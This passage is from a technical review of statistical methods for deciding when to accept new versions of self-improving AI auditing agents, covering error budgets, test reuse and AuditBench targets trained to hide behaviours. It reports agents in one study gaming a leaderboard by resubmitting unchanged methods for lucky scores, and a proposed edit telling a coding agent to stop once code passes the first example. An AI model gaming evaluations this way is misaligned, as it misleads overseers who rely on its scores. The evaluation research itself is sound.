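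The compute requirement is also hard to generalize to other tasks. A share of 19.4% is about 5,200 runs per generation, which takes little compute for school-style questions but a lot for long investigations. Wang and colleagues also tried smaller tables, with 20 tool-use tasks and up to 12 candidates. On one, the simple method that assumes the best and worst values for missing scores accepted a candidate after 53 of 220 runs. On another, where no candidate qualified, it had still not reached a verdict after 220 of 260 runs. BranchCert without predictions gave the correct verdict on all seven small tables in replays.

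### Stopping on precision alone

Some evaluators want a precise score for one system, with no comparison or margin. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' results to choose which questions to ask a new model. With a fixed budget, their method matched the precision of random selection with as little as a fifth of the questions. Its intervals are large-sample approximations, and they are not guaranteed to hold if the evaluator stops when the result looks precise enough.

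*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) turned this approach into a confidence sequence, so the evaluator can stop when the interval reaches a chosen width. In simulations on artificial data, no rule for choosing questions was best in every setting, and choosing them uniformly at random was often competitive with more elaborate rules. If a rule rarely picks certain questions, each of their answers must carry a large weight, so the bettor has to stake less to avoid going broke. The predictions also helped less when the new model differed from the earlier ones. A developer with a new kind of auditing agent could reasonably start by choosing targets at random.

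The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop takes a Bayesian approach. It starts with a prior, a set of assumptions about which scores are plausible, and updates it with the results. This gives a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability if the assumptions are right. By default, optstop uses 97% intervals and stops when they are narrower than a width the user sets. It can also stop when an interval is still too wide but is barely shrinking.

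Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested optstop on three types of score, each at low, medium and high performance. Each of the nine settings had about 200 items with ten attempts at each, and the target width was 5 points. Optstop would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% across all settings, and by 59% to 84% for scores that were either right or wrong, like the outcomes of most test audits. The early estimates differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most.

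In these comparisons, optstop closely reproduced the results of longer runs, but the comparisons do not measure how often its intervals contain the true score. Pilditch describes the guarantee as one about interval width, as distinct from coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value over many repetitions. In a simulation of right-or-wrong scores, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time.

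Bayesian intervals keep their stated meaning under any stopping rule, but only if the model and its prior are right. A confidence sequence needs no prior, and its error limit holds whatever the true score is. Optstop also needs tasks in random order, and the evaluation software it works with does not shuffle them by default. A developer could use optstop to decide how many attempts to run when estimating an agent's performance, but it does not limit false acceptances to 5%, so the decision to accept a new version still needs a test that does.

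## Controlling errors over many generations

A 5% error rate that is strict for a single candidate becomes lenient over a long series. With 20 useless candidates and independent tests, the chance of accepting at least one is 64%. PACE does not prevent this, because its 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. Limiting errors over the whole series requires a stricter gate, and how much stricter depends on which errors matter.

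### Three guarantees

| Guarantee | What it limits | Statistical name |
|---|---|---|
| Per candidate | The chance of accepting a particular useless candidate | Type I error rate |
| Whole series | The chance of ever accepting a useless candidate | Familywise error rate |
| False share | The expected share of accepted candidates that are useless | False discovery rate |

A limit on the false share, the fraction of accepted changes that are useless, allows more mistakes as real improvements accumulate. One useless change makes the false share 100% if it is the only change accepted, but 5% if it is one of 20. If no candidate in the series is any good, every acceptance is false, so the expected false share equals the chance of accepting at least one candidate. The limit applies to the average over many possible series, so the false share in any one developer's log may be much higher.

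*Online multiple testing with e-values* (Xu and Ramdas, 2023) recommends limiting the share of acceptances that are false when the aim is to pick promising candidates for closer study. That limit suits a prompt edit that the developer can undo the next day, since a few useless edits do little harm. An auditing agent that other people rely on needs the guarantee for the whole series. If a false acceptance weakens the agent, dangerous models may pass its audits before anyone notices, and restoring the old prompt does not recall those models.

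A developer can use a lenient gate for everyday changes and a strict one for the few versions that go to other people. If a 5% error allowance is split equally among four such releases, each needs an e-value of 80. If it were split among 40 candidates, each would need 800.

### Sharing 5% over an open-ended series

A developer who doesn't know how many generations there will be cannot divide the error budget equally. The levels have to shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds 5%. One schedule gives generation k the level

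α(k) = 0.05 / (1.645 k²).

The number 1.645 is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, so the infinite series of levels adds up to 5%. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this schedule for AI systems that modify themselves. An e-value gate accepts a candidate when its e-value reaches 1/α(k), which gives the thresholds below. The last column shows roughly how many discordant pairs a candidate with a true win share of 71.5% needs with the best fixed bet.

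| Generation | Level | E-value needed | Discordant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 33 | 37 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 132 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.19% | 526 | 66 |
| 8 | 0.047% | 2,106 | 80 |
| 16 | 0.012% | 8,422 | 95 |
| 30 | 0.0034% | 29,610 | 108 |

With the usual threshold of 20, the same candidate needs about 31 discordant pairs. At generation 8 the threshold is about 100 times as high, but the test is only about 2.5 times as long because a good candidate's e-value grows exponentially. Each doubling of the generation number adds about 15 discordant pairs. The number of audits needed rises from about 120 for a single 5% test to about 300 at generation 8.

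Whatever happened in earlier generations, the chance of a false acceptance in generation k is at most α(k). The chance of at least one false acceptance is therefore at most the sum of the α(k), which is below 5%. The results of different generations need not be independent, but each test must keep its error level regardless of earlier results. Testing each generation with fresh runs on newly drawn targets meets this condition.

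The higher threshold is a bigger problem when the number of audits is capped. At generation 8's significance level, an ordinary test of 40 discordant pairs requires 31 wins instead of 26, and its power to detect the 71.5% candidate falls from 86% to 26%. A developer with a fixed audit budget per generation will therefore find fewer and fewer improvements, even if the proposals are as good as before.

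The developer can reduce this burden in two ways. If they commit to at most 30 generations, dividing the error budget equally gives a constant threshold of 600, or about 67 discordant pairs each time. They can also screen candidates on separate development runs and spend part of the error budget only on those that reach a confirmation test. In the schedule, k then counts confirmation tests, including failed and interrupted ones, rather than proposals. Restarting the software must not reset k to 1.

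*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) gives an example of a schedule that exceeds its budget. Dividing the budget by 2k ln²(k + 1) produces levels that shrink quickly but still add up to 1.69 times the budget, which turns a 5% limit into about 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with 3.39 fixes the problem.

### Gates that protect the whole series

A Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Such proofs are out of reach for agents whose performance developers can only measure with noisy tests. The Statistical Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test and works as follows:

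1. Propose candidates and, if desired, screen them on development data.
2. Freeze one candidate, the incumbent, the scoring method and the test.
3. Reserve the next level from the error budget before seeing any results.
4. Run the paired test and adopt the candidate only if it passes.
5. Record the level as spent, whatever the outcome.

The candidate must not be able to change the grader, the test data or the record of the budget. If the measure of success also stays the same, a 5% budget gives at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement.

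Wu and colleagues compared this gate with simpler ones in simulations of 40 rounds. In one simulation, the system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration routine. A gate that used only a quick screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of the 2,000 simulated series. The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no such changes and reached a final success rate of 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for the screening gate, but it used almost nine times as many comparisons. A betting gate with a 5% limit per candidate also accepted no such changes and matched the Statistical Gödel Machine's success rate with slightly fewer comparisons.

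Four other simulations mixed changes that helped, harmed or had no effect. The Statistical Gödel Machine made a false acceptance in 0.15% to 0.20% of series, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% for the per-candidate gate. However, it finished with a lower score and used more comparisons in all four simulations. About 98.7% to 100% of the reduction in errors came from series in which the only false acceptances were changes with no effect, so the extra strictness prevented very little harm. It would be more valuable for an auditing agent if harmful changes often looked good in tests, but these simulations do not show whether they do.

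Wu and colleagues separately calculated how much power the betting test loses as the significance level shrinks. With at most 512 discordant pairs, the test would accept a candidate with a true win share of 55% in 28.7% of cases at the 5% level, but in only 4.6% at the level for the tenth test. A better test could raise that last figure, but no test limited to 512 discordant pairs can exceed 14.6% at that level.

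In a trial on a real image classifier, the gate accepted one change that raised accuracy by 11.9 points, then rejected another that had gained 0.4 points on development data but won 401 comparisons and lost 405 in the confirmation test. Each confirmation test used 25,000 pairs and took about half a minute, while training took about four hours. For auditing agents, by contrast, testing a prompt change takes far more resources than making it.

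Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed upper bound on how strong the evidence from a single test can be, and the tests' significance levels add up to a finite total, then the expected number of acceptances over an infinite series is finite. A developer who wants to keep improving the agent indefinitely under one lifetime error budget therefore has to keep making the tests more informative.

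Sengupta builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine to design a gate that decides whether to accept an agent's edits to its own prompts and step limits. The incumbent and the candidate attempt the same tasks with the same random seeds. The gate calculates a lower confidence limit for the gain at the current level and subtracts an allowance for how the edit may change the data the agent encounters. It accepts the edit if the result is no lower than minus a tolerated loss. Otherwise it keeps the incumbent, possibly forever.

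Sengupta does not prove that this gate protects the whole series. The allowance depends on how strongly an edit changes the agent's data, and the developer has to estimate this effect. The gate is also largely untested. The system raised the number of programming tasks solved from 24 to 28 out of 52 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, but Sengupta left the gate out of these runs because it took too much time.

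### Limiting the false share

A gate that limits the false share can become more lenient after each acceptance. Xu and Ramdas introduced such a rule, called e-LOND, for hypotheses that arrive one at a time. If R is the number of candidates accepted so far, generation k receives the level

α(k) = q × γ(k) × (R + 1),

where q is the limit on the false share and the γ(k) are fixed shares that add up to at most 1. With q at 5% and the same shrinking shares as before, the threshold at generation 8 is 2,106 if the gate has accepted nothing, 526 if it has accepted three candidates and 263 if it has accepted seven.

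The proof bounds how much a false acceptance in generation k adds to the false share. The candidate's e-value E was at least 1/α(k), so α(k) × E is at least 1, and the series ends with at least R + 1 acceptances. The mistake therefore adds at most α(k) × E/(R + 1), which simplifies to q × γ(k) × E. A useless candidate's E has an expected value of at most 1, so on average generation k adds at most q × γ(k), and all generations together add at most q.

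The proof needs no assumption about how the e-values of different generations are related, because expected values add whether or not the quantities are independent. This matters for self-improving agents because successive candidates share most of their code, are often compared with the same incumbent, and depend on earlier test results.

Many methods based on p-values lack this robustness. LOND, the p-value version of the same rule, needs independent p-values or a particular kind of positive dependence. Without that condition, a useless candidate's p-value could depend on the number of earlier acceptances so that it tends to fall just below the current level. To protect LOND against every such pattern, its levels must be divided by up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k at generation k, which is 2.7 at generation 8 and 4.0 at generation 30. E-values need no correction, because a stricter level requires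 a larger e-value, and larger values use up more of the average of 1 that a useless candidate is allowed. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proved a similar result for batches of hypotheses tested together, which would cover several candidates compared with the same incumbent runs.

Each e-value must still be valid on its own. If a developer tailors a candidate to the targets used to test it, the candidate's e-value may average more than 1 even if the candidate is no better on other targets, and e-LOND cannot correct that.

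*e-GAI* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a related rule, e-LORD. It uses a fraction of the remaining error allowance for each test and can change that fraction during the series, for example by raising it after several rejections, whereas e-LOND fixes all the shares in advance. A test at level α(k) uses α(k)/(R + 1) of the allowance, so the same amount permits a higher level after more acceptances. This flexibility requires each e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 given all the earlier decisions, which is a stronger condition than e-LOND's.

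Older p-value methods restore some of the budget after each acceptance, but e-LORD's budget only shrinks, because Zhang and colleagues found no safe way to restore it when the tests may depend on each other in unknown ways. Over a long series, the budget can fall so low that hardly any candidate can pass, a problem known as alpha-death. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues offer variants of their methods for very long series.

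### TRUST

TRUST, a gate by Gao and colleagues, adapts e-LORD to self-improving agents. It divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds. With a budget of 30% and 30 rounds, each round can spend 1%, so the required e-value is 100 before the first acceptance, 50 after one and 33 after two. Before each test, a language model reads the proposal and the history and can raise or lower that round's share. Poor adjustments can waste the budget, but the guarantee still holds. In one comparison, the final score was 44.9% with these adjustments and 43.8% without them, a difference smaller than either score's standard error.

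Gao and colleagues compared TRUST with four other gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading comprehension) and APPS (programming). They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran every combination for 30 rounds with five random seeds. Each gate could test a candidate on at most 40 tasks per round. A change counted as false if it did not raise the score on 300 separate test tasks. The table averages the results over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

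| Gate | Final gain | False share | Improving candidates accepted | Largest drop along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 points | 45.59% | 51% | 5.0 points |
| PACE | 22.4 points | 1.1% | 8% | 0.01 points |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 2.8 points | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 points |

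Greedy acceptance can let a harmful change through. In one case, a proposal told the programming agent to stop once its code would pass the first example in the problem. On 40 tasks, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose by 4 points, so the greedy gate accepted the change. On the 300 test tasks, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0% because the agent now overlooked cases that the first example did not cover.

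TRUST finished ahead of PACE in all six combinations, by 2.4 points on average, although PACE had the lower false share. Both gates rejected most of the improving candidates and still gained about as much as greedy acceptance or more. This is probably because Gao and colleagues had planted serious weaknesses in the starting agent, such as an instruction to answer every HotpotQA question with the first title in the supplied text, so a gate needed to accept only a few large repairs. An auditing agent that has already been revised many times may not have such easy gains left.

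The Bernstein gate accepted no updates, and the Hoeffding gate accepted three in 30 runs. Both were allowed a 50% chance of any false acceptance in the series, which is very lenient, so their failure more likely came from using insensitive tests on only 40 tasks. By the standard Hoeffding formula, a candidate must lead by 32 points in the first round and by 47 in the tenth. At the same error levels, PACE's bet would accept a candidate with six wins and no losses in the first round (a 15-point lead) and one with 11 wins and no losses in the tenth (a 27.5-point lead). The comparison is therefore weak evidence against limiting false acceptances over a whole series, and stronger evidence against using these two tests to do so on so few tasks.

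TRUST's guarantee is also weaker than those of the other statistical gates. Because TRUST tolerates a loss of up to 10 points, an acceptance counts as false only if the new version is at least 10 points worse. On average, up to 30% of accepted changes may be that bad. The guarantee doesn't limit smaller losses, so an agent could lose 9 points at every acceptance without violating it. The measured share of false acceptances, 2.78%, is well below the 30% limit, but it comes from these particular proposals and agents.

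The tolerated loss had a large effect on the results for HotpotQA with DeepSeek:

| Tolerated loss | Final gain | False share | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 points | 4.9 points | 0% | 0 |
| 10 points | 11.6 points | 10% | 0.02 points |
| 15 points | 11.6 points | 58% | 5.3 points |

With no tolerance, TRUST accepted nothing, like the Bernstein gate. With a 15-point tolerance, more than half of the changes it accepted brought no improvement. Ties help explain these acceptances, because each tie is evidence against a large loss. Without TRUST's correction for reused tasks, 40 ties in a row would raise its e-value to about 9 with a 10-point tolerance and about 45 with a 15-point tolerance. Under the wider tolerance, a change that has no effect could therefore pass once the gate has accepted two others.

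### Small losses that add up

The losses that a gate tolerates can add up even when some of the accepted changes are real improvements. Suppose 90% of candidates lose 1 point, 10% gain 3 points, and the gate tolerates a loss of 2 points. Even if the gate measured every candidate without error, it would accept them all. The agent would lose 0.6 points per generation on average, or 18 points over 30 generations. Spreading an error budget over the series would not prevent this, because none of these acceptances counts as false. Feng, Emerson and Simon described the same danger for medical software updates in 2021 and called it bio-creep.

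This did not happen to TRUST with a 10-point tolerance, where the average largest drop was at most 0.27 points in each of the six combinations. But the test was mild, since it ran for only 30 rounds and large improvements were available, and the theory does not rule the problem out. Gao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the final gain that subtracts every accepted loss up to the tolerance, and adding test tasks does not eliminate that term. The drop of 5.3 points with a 15-point tolerance also shows that losses can become substantial within 30 rounds.

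Requiring a strict gain at every acceptance removes the problem, but it also blocks changes that help in other ways, such as making audits cheaper. For those changes, the developer can also compare each candidate with a fixed early version, as Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest. Testing must then show that the candidate is no more than 2 points worse than the incumbent, and likewise for the fixed version. Barring a false acceptance, the total loss relative to the fixed version stays within 2 points, however many generations pass. The second comparison needs fresh runs of the early version, which increases the number of audits by about half.

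Comparing new versions with a fixed early version gives less protection as the agent improves. Once the agent is 20 points better than the early version, it could lose all 20 points and still pass that comparison. The developer can prevent this by moving the reference forward, but only to a version that has passed a strict test of improvement over the old reference. If the reference moved forward after every acceptance, it would always be the incumbent, and losses could add up as before.

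Another part of Sengupta's system compares updates with stored results instead of an old version. It keeps the agent's best score on each of a set of past tasks, and holds back an update that falls too far short of those scores. This avoids rerunning an old version, but it would work badly for audits, where results depend heavily on chance. An agent that finds a target's hidden behaviour in 40% of runs has a 92% chance of at least one success in five attempts. An unchanged agent compared with its best results from five attempts would therefore appear to have lost about 52 percentage points.

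## Reusing the same test models

An error budget for a series of tests works only if each test stays within its own error level. A developer who compares successive versions on the same target models can break that condition, even with an anytime-valid test.

### Why anytime validity does not cover reuse

An e-process is valid because a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 50% chance of winning the next discordant pair, given everything known so far. This holds even if someone checks the score early, since the score reveals only finished pairs. It is no longer guaranteed if earlier results were used to design the candidate and the same targets come up again.

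Suppose one AuditBench target has a hidden bias towards Russia in policy discussions, and the old version of the agent missed it in its last audit. The developer reads the transcript and adds a line to the prompt telling the agent to ask about Russian foreign policy. The new version will probably beat the old one on this target. On other targets the extra line may only waste time, so the new version could be no better overall. The bettor still makes money, because anyone who knew how the new version was made could have predicted the result. Fresh runs do not solve the problem, since the target still has the same bias.

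Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, and it invalidates claims about new targets. With fresh runs, the test can still support the weaker claim that the candidate is better on the fixed pool of targets.

Shawn acknowledges that PACE has this limit and treats the effect of reusing the same 40 problems as an empirical question. His experiments found few false acceptances, but they barely tested the assumption, because the proposer in the published algorithm receives only the current version of the agent. Test results can therefore influence later candidates only through the changes that the gate accepts, and PACE accepted at most about one change per run. A proposer that reads failed transcripts would get far more information about the pool.

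Gao and colleagues ran a stress test with much heavier reuse. An agent answered HotpotQA questions, a proposer revised it using feedback from 20 of them, and a greedy gate kept any change that raised the score on the same 20. The score on those questions rose by 24.4 points. On 100 other questions, the score was 5.1 points above its starting level after the first round but 2.2 points below it by the tenth.

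In one accepted change, for example, the proposer stored a question about a Lady Gaga remix album and its answer in the agent's memory, and the agent then got that question right. But a test question containing the word "album" brought up the same memory, which changed how the agent selected its sources and made it drop a paragraph it needed. Across the 100 test questions, the change lowered 13 scores and raised none.

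### The best of 150 useless candidates

Reusing test models can invalidate the test even if nobody reads a transcript. Suppose a developer has 150 candidates, none better than the incumbent. The developer compares each one with the incumbent, collecting 100 discordant pairs per candidate, then picks the candidate with the best score and runs the e-value test on the results already collected.

Each candidate wins 50 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The largest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, so the best candidate wins about 63 pairs.

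If z is the candidate's lead in standard errors, wins minus losses over n pairs equals z√n. For a small stake λ, the logarithm of the bettor's total is approximately

λz√n − nλ²/2.

This is largest when λ = z/√n, where it equals z²/2. The total is then exp(z²/2), about 30 when z is 2.6. The exact total for 63 wins and 37 losses with a stake of 0.26 is also about 30. Any stake from 0.17 to 0.34 brings the total above 20, so a candidate with no advantage can pass a 5% gate without the bettor finding the ideal stake.

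PACE's default stake has the same weakness. Winning 28 of 40 discordant pairs gives a total of 20.8, and there is a 71% chance that at least one of 150 useless candidates will win that many. Real candidates resemble each other and often share the incumbent's runs, so their scores are correlated and the winner's lead is smaller.

Testing the winner on fresh pairs restores the 5% limit. If the developer wrote all 150 candidates before seeing any results, dividing the 5% equally among them would also work, and each candidate would need an e-value of 3,000. If earlier results influenced later candidates, dividing by 150 is not enough, because different results would have led to different candidates.

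### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen and colleagues faced this problem on a large scale in a study from August 2026. They had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents train a known fault, such as deception, out of small language models. In each iteration, an agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's score on a set of benchmarks, usually three to five. The agents shared a leaderboard and could build on each other's code. The loop was the same as for improving an auditing agent, although these agents were improving training methods.

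The teams scored roughly 150 methods per fault. Chen and colleagues note that the winner's score is "biased upwards" because it is the maximum of many noisy evaluations. Some agents exploited this noise by resubmitting unchanged methods in the hope of a higher score. These resubmissions made up 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed among the 1,601 methods they monitored. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky re-run of an already effective method reached the top three on its leaderboard.

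The study had three layers of protection. The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions. Each fault also had another benchmark that was completely hidden from the agents, and the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so these benchmarks could no longer serve as a neutral test of the chosen methods. They therefore tested those methods with Petri audits, which they had not used to select anything. In the audits, the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length.

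This is good evidence that the methods improved on untrained models. It says much less about which of the leading methods was best. For two faults, the researchers also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. Lower scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
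| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the benefit appears by the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that there may have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, that the small models may have been near their limit, or that the returns were steady but slow. They consider four methods per fault too few to tell which explanation is right. Lucky scores at the top would also produce this pattern.

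Hiding the questions did not prevent agents from specialising in one benchmark. A team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) was scored on a single benchmark, and its winning method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score. On three other benchmarks for the same fault, the method closed 69% of the gap on one, closed 2% on another and widened the gap by 12% on the third. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and the winners' average change on benchmarks they had not worked on was close to zero. New questions from the same benchmark would not have exposed this specialisation. A final test of an auditing agent therefore needs different kinds of targets as well as new ones.

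An audit also stops being an independent test once someone optimises for it. In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, using the Petri score as its objective. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is again the highest of many noisy scores, and it was measured with the same audit that was used to guide the search.

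### Fresh targets, sealed pools and bare verdicts

The most direct remedy is to test every generation on new targets. As Shawn notes, this restores validity, but a self-improving agent rarely has a steady supply of fresh labelled data. An option that needs less new data is to let the loop use a development pool freely and keep a sealed pool for testing the final version. This guarantees validity only for that last decision, not for the changes accepted along the way.

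A third option is to reuse one pool but reveal only whether each candidate was accepted. Each comparison is then determined by its generation and by which earlier candidates passed, so the loop can produce only a limited number of comparisons, whatever the pool contains. Suppose there are at most 30 generations and the developer retires the pool after the third acceptance. There are 30 possible comparisons with no earlier acceptance, 435 with one and 4,060 with two, or 4,525 in total. The tester can divide the 5% error budget equally among them, which gives a threshold of 90,500. The argument still holds if the proposer makes random choices, as long as those choices do not depend on the pool.

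The table gives rough numbers of targets for detecting a candidate with the AuditBench success rates, assuming one pair of runs per target.

| Design for 30 generations | Discordant pairs per test | Targets in total | What the proposer may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh targets every time | 67 | 3,800 | Everything, after each decision |
| One pool, verdicts only | 120 | 230 | Accepted or rejected |
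| Sealed pool, one final test | 31 | 60 | Nothing before the final decision |

Revealing only verdicts greatly reduces the number of targets needed, but the proposer can't learn from failures on the pool and needs separate development targets for that. The rule is also easy to break by accident. Reporting each result as one of ten score levels would raise the number of discordant pairs required from 120 to about 730. The length of a test also reveals information about the candidate, because a strong candidate passes sooner.

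Organisers of machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, since entrants can submit repeatedly to a leaderboard based on the same hidden data. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed an algorithm that shows an entrant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the old score stays, so entrants learn very little from most submissions. Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for the method and found that it worked well on real submissions from a Kaggle competition.

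However, the Ladder needs a lot of data. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), when one entrant holds M accounts, the number of samples needed to keep the error within ε grows as M/ε³, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many samples. With one account, an error of 5 percentage points would require 8,000 samples, ignoring constants. Parallel agents that each receive their own feedback would count as separate accounts.

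The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, combines an open development set with a hidden one. When an analyst asks for a score, the algorithm compares the scores on the two sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the development score, which reveals almost nothing new about the hidden set. If they disagree, it returns the hidden score plus random noise, and after a fixed number of disagreements the hidden set is used up. The noise has to be large enough to hide individual items but smaller than the gains the developer wants to measure, so this method also needs a large pool. Both methods suit collections of thousands of short questions better than a few dozen target models.

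### TRUST's correction

TRUST, the gate that limits the share of accepted changes that are false, allows reuse but makes the test stricter to compensate. Each round uses 40 of the 200 tasks in the pool and then returns them, so in the 11th round about 89% of the tasks drawn have appeared before. Before each draw, the tester calculates ζ, the probability that the next task has been used before, and raises the break-even gain by 2βζ. The correction strength β represents how much reuse can improve the apparent performance of a candidate that should fail. At the default β of 0.01, the break-even gain rises by at most 2 points.

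Gao and colleagues varied β on HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model, using five runs for each value.

| Correction strength β | Largest rise in break-even gain | Final gain | False share | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 10.97 points | 23.33% | 1.27 points |
| 0.01 | 2 points | 11.58 points | 10% | 0.02 points |
| 0.03 | 6 points | 7.13 points | 0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 10 points | 2.80 points | 0% | 0 |

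A small correction seems to help and a large one blocks useful changes, but the figures are very uncertain. The false share of 23.33% has a standard error of 14.53 points. Any stricter test would also accept fewer useless changes, whether or not reuse had caused them. TRUST tolerates a loss of 10 points, and at the strongest setting the correction cancels that tolerance once every task has been used. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of correcting for reuse from the effect of tolerating less harm.

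TRUST's guarantee holds only if β is large enough to cover the real bias from reuse, and Gao and colleagues leave open how to determine a large enough β from data. In their stress test, the gap between the reused questions and the new ones grew by an average of 2.7 points per round, more than the default correction allows. Their pool had only 20 questions, so the bias in a pool of 200 is probably smaller, but a developer has no reliable way to know by how much.

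### Dividing AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues reserved 12 of AuditBench's 56 targets for developing tools. These cover six of the 14 behaviours, each learned from example conversations in one target and from documents in another. Running the full investigator for every design choice was too expensive, so the researchers quickly checked whether a tool's output pointed to the hidden behaviour. They used these checks to choose settings such as the strength of an intervention on the target's internal activity.

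This limits what the tools could be fitted to, but the published averages appear to include the development targets. Animal welfare and deference to users are development behaviours, and the 64 runs reported for each cover all four of its targets. Another 12 targets share a behaviour with the development set and differ only in their stronger training against confessing. The other 32 targets have eight behaviours that were not in the development set. Sheshadri and colleagues also publish results for each target, so a developer can calculate the success rate on those 32 separately.

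AuditBench is now public, but it is a less useful test for anyone who has already used it to improve an agent. Splitting it into development and test sets by behaviour is safer than splitting it at random. With a random split, a version that has learned to look for flattery on a development target would also do well on the flattery targets in the test set.

### Making new targets

Sheshadri and colleagues released the software that makes their targets, so a developer can produce more:

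1. Write a description of a new behaviour.
2. Have language models generate either 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents that describe it.
3. Train a copy of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on one of these sets.
4. Provoke confessions, rewrite them to remove the admission, and train the model on the rewritten versions.
5. Check on 50 scenarios that the model still shows the behaviour.

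Most of this is automatic, but behaviours that differ from the old ones are scarce. Training the old behaviours into another model does not add any. AuditBench also has targets built on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B. These can be used to test whether a tool depends on the underlying model, but they have the same 14 behaviours. Ideally, the person who writes new descriptions should not know what the candidate is good at finding.

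Even new targets may not resemble a model that has developed a hidden behaviour on its own. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that AuditBench's targets learned their behaviours from narrow, deliberate training, which tends to change a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. Behaviour that emerges more diffusely could be harder to find.

An agent can also overfit to the way its targets are made. The best AuditBench tool, for example, gets most of its gain from targets trained on documents. An agent tested only on such targets during development could keep improving on new ones without getting better at auditing targets trained in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best matches future models, and they recommend testing on many kinds. A developer can go further and reserve one training method for the sealed pool.

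## Repeated runs, unreliable graders and changing conditions

Distinct behaviours are scarce, so developers audit each target many times. Each overall AuditBench success rate, for example, comes from 896 runs, 16 on each of 56 targets. Those runs measure the agent's success on these targets quite precisely, but they measure its skill on new behaviours much less precisely because the targets cover only 14 behaviours.

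### Why sixteen runs are not sixteen tests

Repeated runs on one target are all affected by whatever makes that target easy or hard, and they can also share evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator Petri's conversations, all 16 runs on a target used the same 50 saved transcripts. If the hidden behaviour didn't appear in those transcripts, all 16 runs were at the same disadvantage.

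The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike such runs are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between targets:

ρ = variance between targets / (variance between targets + variance between runs on the same target).

If ρ is 0, two runs on one target are no more alike than two runs on different targets, and if it is 1, every run on a target has the same result. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured ρ by giving agents each question 64 times. On GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest.

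The design effect is the factor by which this similarity raises the variance of an average. With m runs per target, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 16 runs and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.3 = 5.5, so the 16 runs give about as much information as 2.9 independent runs. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice with about 45 questions per rule, ρ was about 0.90 and the design effect was about 40. The margin of error for a model's score grew from 1.2 to 7.5 points. None of the four closest comparisons between top models was significant once each rule counted as one observation.

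Extra runs on the same targets cannot reduce the variance between targets. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, that variance is five times the variance between runs. With 400 runs in total, testing 100 targets four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing 10 targets 40 times each.

These figures apply to one agent's success rate. In a paired comparison, both versions face the same targets, which cancels much of the effect of their difficulty. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how language models name people, warns that the usual design effect would correct such a comparison in the wrong direction. The relevant ρ for a gate is that of the difference between the versions, which is high if the candidate helps on some behaviours and hurts on others.

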